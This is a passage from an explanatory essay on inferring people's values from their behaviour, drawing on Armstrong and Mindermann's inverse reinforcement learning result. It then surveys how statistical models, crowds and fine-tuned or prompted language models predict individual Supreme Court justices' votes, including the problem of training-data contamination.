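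In each of the 38 cases, both hypotheses assign a probability of 0.9 to a vote for the prosecution and 0.1 to a vote for the defendant. The likelihood ratio is therefore one however the judge voted, so only the two remaining cases can provide evidence about which hypothesis is right.

| Votes in the two dividing cases | Probability if the judge sides with the prosecution | Probability if the judge reads literally | Effect on the odds |
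|---|---|---|---|
| Both for the prosecution | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 times higher for "sides with the prosecution" |
| One each way | 0.18 | 0.18 | None |
| Both for the defendant | 0.01 | 0.81 | 81 times higher for "reads literally" |

If the hypotheses started out equally likely, two votes for the prosecution would make the first about 99 percent likely. But there is an 18 percent chance of a split, which would leave the hypotheses still equally likely after 40 cases. There is also a 1 percent chance of strong evidence for the wrong rule.

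The usual test of a model would barely reveal a mistake. On more cases like these 40, a stand-in with the right rule would match 90 percent of the judge's votes, and one with the wrong rule would match 86 percent. If the mix of cases changed so that the rules disagreed half the time, the wrong rule would fall to 50 percent, no better than a coin toss. (How far real models fall on unfamiliar cases is something researchers have to measure.)

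More cases help only if the rules predict different votes in them. A third rule, such as "sides with the prosecution unless the defendant is a company", would fit the record exactly as well as the first if no company had ever been a defendant, and a thousand more trials of individuals wouldn't help distinguish them.

### Separating what a person wants from the person's mistakes

The factor of 81 also depends on how often the judge departs from the rule. If that happens 30 percent of the time, two votes that fit the rule multiply its odds by only about five. At 50 percent the votes are not evidence either way, and at 90 percent they are evidence against the rule. A judge who wants defendants to win but errs nine times in ten will vote for the prosecution as often as a judge who wants the prosecution to win and errs one time in ten. The first description is implausible, but our reason for rejecting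 it doesn't come from the votes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what someone wants from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The result, *p*(*R*), is the person's policy, or what he or she would do in every possible situation.

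Armstrong and Mindermann then give the observer an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the policy is already known in full. For a judge, this would mean knowing the vote in every case that could ever arise. Even so, any reward function at all fits the policy, provided that one pairs it with a suitable planner. Three such pairs are especially simple:

- The judge values nothing, and the planner produces the votes regardless.
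- The judge is perfectly rational and values casting exactly the votes that he or she casts, including any that we would call mistakes.
- The judge values the opposite of every vote cast, and the planner always picks the worst option.

The natural response is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any pair that fits must generate the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three strange pairs come close to that minimum, because each consists of the policy and a few extra instructions. They argue that a sensible explanation needs a longer program, because it has to specify which decisions were mistakes and how serious they were. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers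 affect how much people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of a person's errors would have to include many such details.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible explanation from its exact opposite. If we reverse every value in *R* and make the planner pursue whatever it would have avoided, the two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. The reversed explanation is only slightly longer than the original.

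The claim about the length of sensible explanations is the most open to challenge. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, supported partly by the failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple method. A person's values and habits of thought may actually produce the behaviour, so the shortest program might well contain them. The argument may also apply too widely. One could "explain" the history of the universe with a single law that those events occur, but few people conclude that physicists are wrong to look for simple laws. The problem of the reversed explanation remains, though, because it rests on a proof that needs only a programming language in which reversing things is easy.

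None of this prevents prediction, since all the rival explanations imply the same votes. In a later post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong distinguishes predicting people from working out their preferences in order to satisfy them. If a stand-in had a judge's vote for every possible case, it could copy those votes. But a real record covers a few hundred or a few thousand cases, and a stand-in has to predict votes in others. If a judge once voted for a harsh sentence after misreading the statute, a model that treats the vote as an expression of the judge's values will repeat the mistake in new cases.

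### Assumptions, questions and stated reasons

People judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and they think a machine would need some too. Their result therefore leaves open whether a machine could infer values from behaviour if it were given such assumptions, and the practical question is how good those assumptions can be.

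Researchers most often assume that people usually choose what is best for them but make random errors, as in the two-rule example. Some have improved on this assumption by adding known biases, such as impatience or a dislike of risk. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews this work, including evidence from an experiment that a wrong model of human reasoning can cause large errors in the inferred values and that a more accurate model reduces them. Other researchers have tried to learn the model from data but met serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate expect every such model to remain partly wrong and ask how wrong it can be before the inferred values become unreliable.

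Well-chosen questions can also help. In the two-rule example, one new case in which the literal reading favours the defendant would shift the odds by a factor of nine, more than the combined effect of the 38 cases on which the rules agree. Researchers can invent such cases and put them to ordinary people, but to study a justice they have to wait for the Court to take one.

Questions have a limit, however, which Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and believe from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and believe from his confident manner that he is ahead. Her call fits both explanations. We could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but to interpret that play we would again have to assume that she usually acts sensibly to get what she wants. We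 could also examine the procedure by which she decides. If the procedure is to call only when her estimated chance of winning is above one half, she seems to want money. But to examine a human's procedure this way, we would have to know what the processes in her brain represent.

A judge's own explanation of her values is also evidence, but someone has to decide how far to trust it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people have views about their own values, but cite evidence that these views change with the order of the questions. In one study of choices between gambles, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers. People are also poor at noticing their own biases.

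### How far written opinions help

Judges, unlike most people, publish reasons for many of their decisions. Their opinions show what a case was about and how Roberts's reasoning differed from Sotomayor's in *Paroline*. Opinions can also reveal differences among justices on the winning side. In *Schuette v. Coalition to Defend Affirmative Action* (2014), the Court upheld Michigan's ban on considering race in university admissions, but no single reason had majority support. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery describe Scalia and Thomas as supporting the result from the right and Stephen Breyer as supporting it from the left.

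A written opinion can also help distinguish between two rules when both predict the same vote. If the judge in the two-rule example wrote in one of the 38 cases that the statute's wording was unfortunate but binding, that would be some evidence for the literal rule. How much depends on what a judge who simply favoured the prosecution would have written. Such a judge might also appeal to the wording whenever it helped, because it makes a better public argument than a preference for prosecutors. If both kinds of judge would have written the same 38 opinions, the opinions leave the odds unchanged, as the votes did. An opinion in which the judge accepts an unwelcome result because of the wording is stronger evidence, since a judge who cared only about results would have less reason to write it.

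Majority opinions raise a further difficulty because the author needs colleagues' votes. In *Paroline*, Kennedy needed all four justices who joined him, so he had to give reasoning that all five could accept. An author may therefore leave out the reason that mattered most to them, or include one that mattered only to a colleague. A model trained on the text could mistake the compromise for the author's own view.

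Sotomayor's dissent had no such constraint, since nobody joined it. Solo dissents and concurrences are probably the best evidence of an individual justice's reasons, though they are still attempts to persuade. In the 2024 term, Roberts left much less of this evidence than Thomas did.

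## Predicting a vote from the type of case or from colleagues' votes

A justice's ideal point can't predict a vote by itself, and the Court's opinion comes too late to use in a forecast. Before language models, forecasters therefore relied mostly on coarse facts known in advance, such as who was suing whom, what the dispute was about, and which lower court had ruled. None of their models used the text of the briefs, yet one predicted some justices' votes better than a panel of leading lawyers did.

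### Eleven trees and six facts

The organisers of the forecasting contest for the October 2002 term had a convenient Court to study, because the same nine justices had sat together since 1994 and decided 628 cases. Martin, Quinn and colleagues, in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, describe the six facts that they recorded about each case:

- the federal circuit, or regional appeals court, that it came from (they counted a state case under the circuit that covers the state)
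- the subject of the case
- the type of petitioner, the party asking the Court to overturn the ruling below
- the type of respondent, the party defending that ruling
- whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

They built classification trees from these facts. A classification tree is a series of questions, each depending on the answer to the previous one, that ends in a prediction. A program picks the questions that best separate one kind of vote from the other in past cases.

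The first two trees predicted whether the Court would be unanimous, one in the liberal direction and one in the conservative. If only one of them predicted unanimity, that was the forecast for all nine justices. Otherwise the model used nine more trees, one for each justice. These predicted liberal or conservative votes, which the organisers then translated into votes to affirm or reverse. For example, a liberal vote on a conservative ruling counts as a vote to reverse, as the Washington University project page explains. Some trees also used the predicted votes of other justices. David Souter's tree, described in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the project, started from Ruth Bader Ginsburg's predicted vote and always predicted that Souter would vote in the same direction.

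Sandra Day O'Connor's tree had four questions:

1. Was the ruling below liberal? If so, predict a vote to reverse.
2. If it was conservative, did it come from the Second, Third, DC or Federal Circuit? If so, predict a vote to affirm.
3. If it came from anywhere else, was the respondent the United States?
4. If the case is still open, what is its main subject?

In *Lawrence v. Texas*, a Texas appeals court had upheld a state law against gay sex. Because that was a conservative ruling from a state in the Fifth Circuit, the tree continued to its later questions and predicted a vote to reverse. Washington University's *Lawrence v. Texas* lists the full forecast as a 5–4 reversal with O'Connor in the majority. The Court reversed 6–3, and the model missed only Anthony Kennedy's vote. One of the three experts on the case expected the Court to uphold the law.

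The tree did worse on affirmative action. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, an appeals court had allowed the University of Michigan's law school to consider race in admissions. Because that ruling was liberal, the tree's first question led it to predict that O'Connor would vote to reverse. Instead she wrote the opinion upholding the programme. On the same day, in *Gratz v. Bollinger*, she voted to strike down the university's programme for undergraduates. All six facts were the same in both cases, so the tree had to predict the same vote in each and could be right in only one.

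### The trees against the experts

The human forecasters in the contest were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers. Of these 83 people, 38 had clerked for Supreme Court justices. Each predicted cases in their own field, and usually three people predicted the same case without consulting one another. They could use any information they liked but, like the model, had to make their predictions before oral argument.

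| | Case outcomes right | Individual votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 51 of 68 (75.0%) | 400 of 600 (66.7%) |
| Experts | 101 of 171 (59.1%) | 1,015 of 1,494 (67.9%) |

The experts' score on outcomes rises to about 65 percent if their majority view on each case is used, and chance could then plausibly explain the gap. Because of a bug, the forecasts first posted online didn't match the trees, and the organisers later replaced those forecasts.

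The model and the experts were level on votes but far apart on outcomes mostly because of O'Connor. The experts predicted her votes less accurately than any other justice's, and the model predicted them much better. She sat near the middle of a divided Court, so a mistake about her vote was more likely to make the forecast of the outcome wrong than a mistake about John Paul Stevens, at the liberal end. The model was also clearly more accurate than the experts on Kennedy and William Rehnquist. The experts did best on justices at either end of the ideological range.

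Sherry (2004), in *What's Law Got to Do With It?*, breaks the average scores down by justice and subject, and the results vary widely. In economic cases, the model predicted 87 percent of O'Connor's votes correctly and the experts 56 percent. In cases about the powers of courts, the model got one of Ginsburg's eight votes right, while the experts got 95 percent right. In five cases about federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states, the model got none of her votes right and the experts got them all. These samples are tiny, but using the model as a stand-in for Ginsburg would have produced the wrong vote in 12 of those 13 cases.

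Martin and colleagues think the cases about courts' powers turned on details that the six facts left out. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, the Court had to decide whether an employer could move a case from state to federal court when the statute let employees sue in either. The model predicted a 5–4 reversal. All three experts predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0, and it did.

Sherry, a law professor who was one of the experts, concludes from the pattern that the liberal justices followed the law, the conservatives followed their politics, and O'Connor and Kennedy did neither. One term is too little evidence for that, as Sherry partly concedes. The term was also unusual, because the liberals won more of the close cases than the conservatives for the first time in nine years. The coding was unreliable too. When Harold Spaeth later recoded about 34 cases that the organisers had classified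 themselves, he gave 16 of them different codes. Sherry also discloses that all three of her forecasts were wrong and that the model got the outcome right each time.

### A forest that learns as it goes

The 2002 trees worked only for those nine justices, so they were out of date once Rehnquist died and O'Connor retired a few years later. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) presents a method designed to work for any term and any set of justices, tested on about 240,000 votes in 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015.

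They used a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. A single tree is erratic, since a small change in the training cases can change the questions it uses to sort cases. Each tree in the forest is trained on a random sample of past votes, using random subsets of the facts. If 101 trees were each right 55 percent of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 84 percent of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because real trees are trained on overlapping data and share many mistakes.

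For each term, Katz and colleagues trained the forest only on earlier terms. They started with 125 trees, and at the start of each new term they added five more trained on the enlarged record. When the Court's membership changed, they trained a new forest.

The forest had many more inputs than the 2002 model. Besides facts about the case, they included running tallies of how often each justice had voted to reverse, voted in the liberal direction and dissented, and how far each tally differed from the Court's as a whole. Katz and colleagues also measured how far the lower court's ruling was from the justice's usual direction. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2014) tested an earlier version of the model on the years from 1953 to 2013 in *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*. In that version, facts about the case supplied about 23 percent of the predictive power, and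 background facts such as the party of the appointing president about 4 percent. Most of the rest came from the tallies and the differences between them. These shares are rough because many of the inputs overlap, but they suggest that the model got most of its accuracy from a justice's general habits and rather little from the case.

The final version predicted 71.9 percent of votes and 70.2 percent of cases correctly. (The article's scores for each type of vote imply a figure closer to 70 percent of votes.) "Always reverse" is a poor baseline over two centuries, because the Court affirmed more often than it reversed for most of its history. Katz and colleagues instead used a rule that predicts whichever result was more common in the previous ten terms. That rule predicted 66.2 percent of votes and 67.5 percent of cases correctly. They chose ten terms with hindsight because that number was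 close to the best possible, which gave the rule some advantage.

The model's lead over the baseline shrank after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005, and Katz and colleagues could not tell whether the Court had changed in some lasting way. The narrow lead in Stiglitz's re-run on the 2024 term suggests that the weakness persisted. The 2014 version was particularly poor at predicting affirmances, identifying 767 of the 2,623 cases in which the Court affirmed. It was right in 69.7 percent of all cases, compared with 66 percent for always predicting reversal.

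Some justices were much easier to predict than others. The 2014 version did well on William O. Douglas, William Brennan and Clarence Thomas, all far from the centre, and badly on Felix Frankfurter and the second John Marshall Harlan. It predicted Rehnquist well until he became chief justice in 1986, when its accuracy began to fall. Apparently, a new role can change how a person votes enough that their past votes become less useful for predicting later ones.

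Aaron Kaufman and colleagues built a model that combined information from oral argument with the facts about each case. It correctly predicted 74 percent of outcomes between 2005 and 2015, about six percentage points better than always predicting a win for the petitioner. But Stiglitz notes that they tested the model on randomly chosen cases instead of on whole terms held out from training, which may have inflated the score. The model also predicted only case outcomes, so its score tells us little about whether a model can stand in for one justice.

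### What crowds can do

People have predicted more accurately than any of these models. In FantasySCOTUS, an online league founded by Blackman, who also worked on the random forest, players predict the justices' votes. According to Reason's *The Supreme Court and the Wisdom of Crowds*, its 5,000 members made more than 11,000 predictions in the 2009 term. *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*, by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, later analysed over 600,000 predictions and tried more than 275,000 ways of combining them. It reports 80.8 percent accuracy in predicting case outcomes, in simulations that tested each method on decisions it had not learned from.

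The league's yearly results vary more than that single figure suggests. The crowd predicted 81 percent of cases correctly in the 2021 term and 75 percent in the 2022 term (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2022*), then 83 percent in 2023 and 76 percent in 2024 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024*, 2025). Muzyka, the 2024 winner, scored 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points, which at ten points a vote is 484 of 495 votes.

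That score needs some caution because Muzyka was the best of a large field, and the crowd as a whole predicted about 80 percent of the votes correctly. Players can also read press commentary, listen to the argument, notice how long the Court is taking, and wait until just before the decision to finalize their forecasts. The experts of 2002 could do none of this after argument, which may be part of why they did so much worse. Even so, the crowd's results show that votes are more predictable than the results from the trees and forests suggested, at least for someone who knows the case in detail and can wait.

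### Replacing a justice with the other eight

In *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2011) ask whether an algorithm could replace a justice if it were given the other eight votes and the Court's past record, but no information about the law or the case. Their question is closer than the other forecasters' to whether a model can stand in for one person's judgment.

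Guimerà and Sales-Pardo first worked out how well such an algorithm could do if the justices had no lasting alliances. In their "ideal court", some cases are easier than others, but two justices who agree in one case are no more likely than any other pair to agree in the next. The best practical guess about the ninth justice's vote is then whatever most of the other eight decided. To simulate this court, they took real cases and shuffled the votes within each one, which keeps a 6–3 decision at 6–3 but changes who was in the minority. Guessing that each justice sided with most of the others was right for 71 percent of these shuffled votes.

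To exploit real alliances, they used a stochastic block model, a tool from the study of social networks. It works like this:

1. Sort the justices into groups and the cases into groups.
2. Find the group that contains the missing justice and the group that contains the current case. Count the votes that justices in the first group cast in cases in the second, and how many of them favoured the petitioner.
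3. Turn the count into a probability. With *n* votes for the petitioner out of *N*, it is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which stays close to one half when there are few votes to go on.
4. Repeat this for other ways of sorting the justices and cases, and average the results, giving more weight to groupings that fit the record better.

Suppose one grouping puts the justice whose vote is missing with two colleagues, and the current case with 20 earlier ones. The three justices have cast 62 known votes in those 21 cases, 54 of them for the petitioner. The probability that the missing vote is also for the petitioner is 55/64, or 0.86. If a second grouping gives 0.60 but fits the record a third as well, the weighted average of the two is 0.79. There are far too many possible groupings to list, so the program samples them.

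The eight known votes show what kind of case this is. If those justices split the same way in earlier cases, the model can predict the ninth justice's vote from how he or she voted in those cases. This method doesn't require placing the justices on a single left–right scale, so it can account for a justice who sides with some colleagues on federalism and others on civil rights.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo tested the model on courts from 1953 to 2004, using up to 150 cases from each period in which the membership stayed the same.

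| Cases | Majority rule | Block model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 83% |
| At least two dissenters | 53% | 73% |
| 5–4 decisions | 28% | 77% |

The 28 percent follows from how the other eight justices split in a 5–4 case. If the missing justice dissented, they split 5–3 and the majority rule is always wrong. If the missing justice was in the majority, they split 4–4 and the rule amounts to a coin toss. The rule is therefore right half the time for five of the nine justices, or 28 percent overall.

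The block model's 83 percent accuracy is well above the experts' 67.9 percent in 2002 and the trees' 66.7 percent. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo call the difference remarkable, though they admit that the comparison isn't straightforward. They used different Court terms and left out cases in which any justice wrote a separate concurrence. More importantly, their algorithm is given the other eight justices' votes. In a unanimous case, it only has to predict a ninth identical vote, whereas the experts had to predict which way the whole Court would go.

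The model can't forecast a case because it needs the other eight justices' votes, which nobody outside the Court knows until the decision comes out and the ninth vote is public too. Katz and colleagues therefore called it "partially predictive" in 2014. The exception would be a case in which one justice doesn't take part. Two cases in the 2002 term ended in a tie, which leaves the lower court's ruling in place, and a ninth vote would have decided them. But the Court doesn't publish who voted which way in a tie, so only the justices could have run the model.

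A justice who is easy for people to predict can be hard to predict from colleagues' votes. Stevens was the easiest justice for the experts of 2002 to predict, but he was fairly hard for the block model because for most of his career he didn't vote consistently with the same colleagues. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo take stable alliances as a sign of settled attitudes towards the law, though they acknowledge that the mix of cases also affects the pattern. As with ideal points, the votes alone don't show what causes it.

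### Votes without reasons

None of these models represents a legal reason. Martin and colleagues describe theirs as "essentially nonlegal". It does not use precedent, the wording of statutes or the Court's own explanations of its decisions. The six facts reflect legal differences only by accident and very roughly, if at all.

The researchers defend their approach by saying that they set out to predict votes. They chose the six facts because the data were available and might plausibly be related to votes, and they warn against reading the trees as explanations. O'Connor tended to affirm conservative rulings from the Second Circuit, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she did so because of where they came from. This hardly matters to a client deciding whether to appeal or settle, who needs the odds and can get them from a pattern that nobody understands.

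Sherry objects that the role of the circuits makes no sense even in hindsight. The tree for Antonin Scalia predicted that he would affirm every conservative ruling from the Third, Fourth, Tenth, DC and Federal Circuits, but only some from the others. Sherry could find nothing that set those five courts apart in their politics or the quality of their work, and suspected a coincidence. A coincidence could still have helped predict one term's cases, but there would be no reason to expect it to last.

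The objection is much stronger against a stand-in than against a forecast. If a program had cast O'Connor's vote, the full explanation for the vote would sometimes be that the case came from the Third Circuit and not the Fourth, which is not a good reason for anyone to lose a lawsuit. The losing side also could not have changed the vote with a better argument, because any two cases with the same six entries get the same result, as *Grutter* and *Gratz* did. With the block model, a party could win the missing justice's vote only by persuading the justice's colleagues. A court presumably has a ninth judge to get another judgment of the case, and the model's vote would not add one.

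Martin and colleagues thought a statistical model could in principle predict which legal principles the justices would adopt, as well as who would win. The model would need many past cases whose legal arguments had been reliably coded, and they saw devising such a code as the hard part.

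## Language models that predict a named justice

Language models remove much of the need to code legal arguments by hand, because they can take the text of a brief or an opinion as input. A language model learns to predict the next word in very large amounts of text, and the patterns it picks up also apply to documents that it has never processed. Researchers have used three methods to give such a model a justice's record:

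- They train a model on the justice's own opinions, so that it produces opinions and decisions in the same manner.
- They fine-tune a model on case files paired with the justice's votes. Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples.
- They leave the model as it is and describe the justice in a prompt, the text that a user types in.

### Nine models trained on nine justices' opinions

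Hamilton (2023), in *Blind Judgement*, built a separate model for each of the nine justices who sat together from 2010 to 2016. Hamilton started with GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and trained it on the cases these justices had decided unanimously. Hamilton then trained nine copies of that model, each on the opinions one justice had written since 2003. Every training example included the subject of the case, a short description of the dispute, the opinion and the decision. For a new case, each of the nine models wrote an opinion and then a decision for or against the party appealing. The forecast was the decision that most of the models reached.

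The system got 60 percent of 96 held-out cases right. The model of Samuel Alito was the most accurate, at 65 percent, and the model of Antonin Scalia was the least, at 50 percent. A single model trained on the Court's majority opinions got 54 percent. With only 96 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the nine models' lead over the single model could be luck, as could most of the differences between justices. Hamilton also compared the system with random guessing, which is usually much easier to beat than always predicting "reverse".

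The opinions themselves were worthless as law, because the models made up precedents and confused the details of real ones. Hamilton argues that if models can beat chance with invented precedents, the Court's real decisions may not always rest on coherent legal reasons. That doesn't follow, because a model can learn from the description of a dispute which side a justice tends to favour, and this would work equally well if the justice had sound legal reasons.

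The descriptions may also have revealed some of the outcomes. Hamilton took them from the syllabus, a summary that the Court publishes with its decision, and had another model shorten them. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examines this problem in rulings of the UK Employment Tribunal. A model that used only phrases hinting at the outcome, 4 percent of the available features, did nearly as well as models that used the full text, but so did a model trained without those phrases. Text written after a decision can therefore still be useful if somebody checks what the model relies on.

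### Fine-tuning a model on case files and votes

Stiglitz used the second method and avoided the syllabus altogether. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each case since the 2010 term, collect the lower court's ruling, the briefs from the parties and from outside groups, and the transcript of oral argument.
2. Use large general-purpose language models to turn these documents into a structured list of features. Besides the lower court and the subject, the list covers how the justices questioned each side and what is legally at stake, such as the consequences for institutions of adopting one rule over another.
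3. Pair each list with a justice and that justice's vote, and fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B on the votes from the 2010 to 2023 terms. Llama is a model that Meta makes available for others to modify, and this version has 70 billion adjustable numbers.
4. For each case in the 2024 term, obtain the probability that each justice will vote to reverse.
5. Simulate the nine votes in each case 10,000 times, using these probabilities. The share of simulations with a majority to reverse is the forecast for the case.

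The second step is necessary because whole briefs contain a lot of irrelevant detail, and a model trained on only about a thousand cases could learn the quirks of individual briefs as if they were general patterns. The quality of this data mattered more than the training settings. Early on, Stiglitz found that a bug had garbled some of the examples, and fixing it raised accuracy by two to four percentage points.

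The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the justice's actual vote. It is 0.11 if that probability was 90 percent, 0.69 if it was 50 percent and 2.3 if it was 10 percent. Confident mistakes therefore carry a much larger penalty than uncertain ones, which pushes the model toward realistic probabilities.

The simulations also have to allow for justices influencing each other or reacting to the same things. If each of the nine had a 60 percent chance of voting to reverse, a majority would reverse 73 percent of the time with independent votes, but 60 percent of the time if all nine always voted together. Stiglitz used earlier data to estimate how correlated the votes are.

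### Results for the 2024 term

The table shows Stiglitz's results for the 2024 term, including the two older models from the previous section, which Stiglitz retrained.

| Forecaster | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Random forest of Katz and colleagues | 68% | 75% |
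| Decision trees of Martin and colleagues | 68% | 72% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

(The random forest falls to 73 percent of cases if it uses only facts known at the time of argument.)

The 82 percent is 46 of 56 cases, about three more than the crowd and five more than the always-reverse rule. Stiglitz's precision and recall figures show that the lead over the rule comes from nine cases in which the model predicted that the Court would affirm. The model was right in seven of them and the rule in the other two. Nine tosses of a fair coin produce seven or more heads about 9 percent of the time, so the case results from this one term are only modest evidence that the model beats the rule. The votes are better evidence, since the model got about 45 more of the 501 right, although votes in the same case are not independent.

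The vote column is the relevant one for a stand-in, and the crowd did clearly better on it than Stiglitz's model. The crowd also had more information, because the model makes its forecast when oral argument ends and uses no outside commentary. Nobody has compared the two with the same information and the same deadline.

The model's probabilities were fairly accurate. Its expected calibration error was 0.058, so a stated probability was off by about six percentage points on average. Its Brier score on votes was 0.17, compared with 0.23 for giving every vote a 65 percent chance of reversal. When it gave one outcome of a case a probability of at least 75 percent, it was right every time. This suggests that a cautious user could accept the model's confident predictions and leave the other cases to a person. But one term has too few cases to rely on a perfect record.

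Accuracy varied widely between justices. Stiglitz doesn't give the always-reverse rule's score for each justice, but readers can calculate it from the other figures to within about one vote.

| Justice | Stiglitz's model | Always "reverse" (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonia Sotomayor | 86% | 68% |
| Ketanji Brown Jackson | 86% | 71% |
| John Roberts | 77% | 73% |
| Brett Kavanaugh | 74% | 74% |
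| Elena Kagan | 71% | 65% |
| Amy Coney Barrett | 70% | 66% |
| Clarence Thomas | 70% | 59% |
| Neil Gorsuch | 70% | 55% |
| Samuel Alito | 67% | 56% |

The model predicted Kavanaugh's votes more accurately than Gorsuch's, but Kavanaugh voted to reverse so often that the model did no better than the rule. For Gorsuch, it did about 15 points better than the rule. With roughly 56 votes per justice, many of these differences could be due to chance. Stiglitz finds that chance is unlikely to explain Sotomayor's lead over Alito, but can't rule it out for her lead over Kagan.

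### How much comes from oral argument

To find out how much the justices' questions contribute, Stiglitz trained a second version of the model without any information from oral argument. It predicted 70 percent of votes and 71 percent of cases correctly, one case fewer than always predicting "reverse". The loss was mainly in votes to affirm, of which the full model identified 61 percent and the version without oral argument 30 percent. With less information about a case, the model relied more on the Court's general tendency to reverse.

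Questions at argument improved accuracy by ten percentage points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but made almost no difference for Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. Without those questions, accuracy for Gorsuch was only about 55 percent, the same as the rule's. Stiglitz suggests that some justices reveal their leanings more openly in their questions, and that others, perhaps including Gorsuch, have a more complicated approach to law that the remaining features don't capture.

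This result limits what we can infer from the 74 percent accuracy about a justice's past decisions. By the time of argument, a justice has studied the case and may have nearly decided it, so hostile questions to one side partly reflect how the justice will vote. A model standing in for an absent justice would have the other eight justices' questions but not the absent one's, so its accuracy would probably be between 70 and 74 percent.

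### Prompting a general model

Prompting requires no additional training data, so it could also be used for a new justice with few votes. Haim and colleagues tested this approach with several general models in *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (2026). According to Stiglitz, the models correctly predicted 76 to 82 percent of case outcomes in the 2023 term, slightly fewer than the human crowd. The best matched the accuracy of Stiglitz's fine-tuned model, although on a different term. These scores are for whole cases, so they don't show how well the models predicted any one justice's votes.

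The Economist built a similar system, SCOTUSbot. Village Magazine reports that SCOTUSbot takes in the briefs and arguments and runs each case ten times to produce a vote count. If the model has Roberts vote to reverse in seven of the ten runs, that count reflects how much the model's answers vary. It can be read as a 70 percent chance that the real Roberts will vote to reverse only if someone has checked such counts against actual votes.

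Stillwell and Harrington's *Predicting the Court* (2026) tested newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every argued case of the October 2025 term, and concluded that the usual scores overstated the models' predictive ability. More capable models have come out since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. That benchmark covers general questions rather than justices' votes, but the finding suggests that current models may be able to do better than the scores above.

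### When the model has already read the decision

A general model's training data may include the decision it is supposed to predict, or news reports about it. This is called contamination, and it means the model may recall the outcome instead of predicting it. The Court had finished the 2023 term by the summer of 2024, so any model trained on later text could have learned the outcomes in Haim and colleagues' test. Stiglitz's main model is less likely to be contaminated, because Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the 2024 term began. But other models extracted the features in the second step. If any of them had learned the outcomes, their descriptions of what was at stake could have hinted at who won.

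Contamination can greatly inflate measured accuracy. On general forecasting questions, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were up to 0.26 more accurate, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the answer predated the end of their training data. Removing those questions eliminated much of the apparent advantage of large commercial models over smaller ones.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured the problem on 100 recent Supreme Court cases. They asked a model called Qwen3.5-35B for the probability that the petitioner would win, using only information from before the decision, and for its reasons. They then split the reasons into single claims and checked when each claim first became public. To see how much each claim mattered, they reran the model with different subsets of the claims and averaged the changes in the forecast. This average is the claim's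 Shapley value, φ (phi). The leaked share of the reasoning is

Σ |φ_i| ℓ_i / Σ |φ_i|,

where ℓ_i is 1 if claim *i* became public after the cut-off date and 0 if it was public before. If three claims have values of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and only the second is leaked, the share is 0.1/0.4, or 25 percent.

| What the model had | Leaked share | Score (1 minus Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to respect the cut-off date | 11.7% | 0.815 |
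| A web search limited to earlier dates | 32.5% | 0.835 |
| The same search, with a check of every claim | 5.9% | 0.818 |

The search let in later information because web pages often carry wrong dates or change after publication. Yet the scores barely differed. Zhang, Chen and Stadie conclude that leaks matter little for court cases, since most of the useful evidence is in older statutes and precedents. By contrast, checking every claim lowered the same model's score from 0.889 to 0.695 when it estimated basketball players' salaries.

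The conclusion about court cases may not carry over to other models. If petitioners won 70 percent of these cases, a forecaster who always gave them a 70 percent chance would score 0.79, only slightly worse than the model did in every version. A model that remembered most of the outcomes would score close to 1. Qwen evidently didn't remember that many, but a larger model might. The method also detects only leaks that appear in the written reasons, and a remembered outcome could influence a forecast without appearing there.

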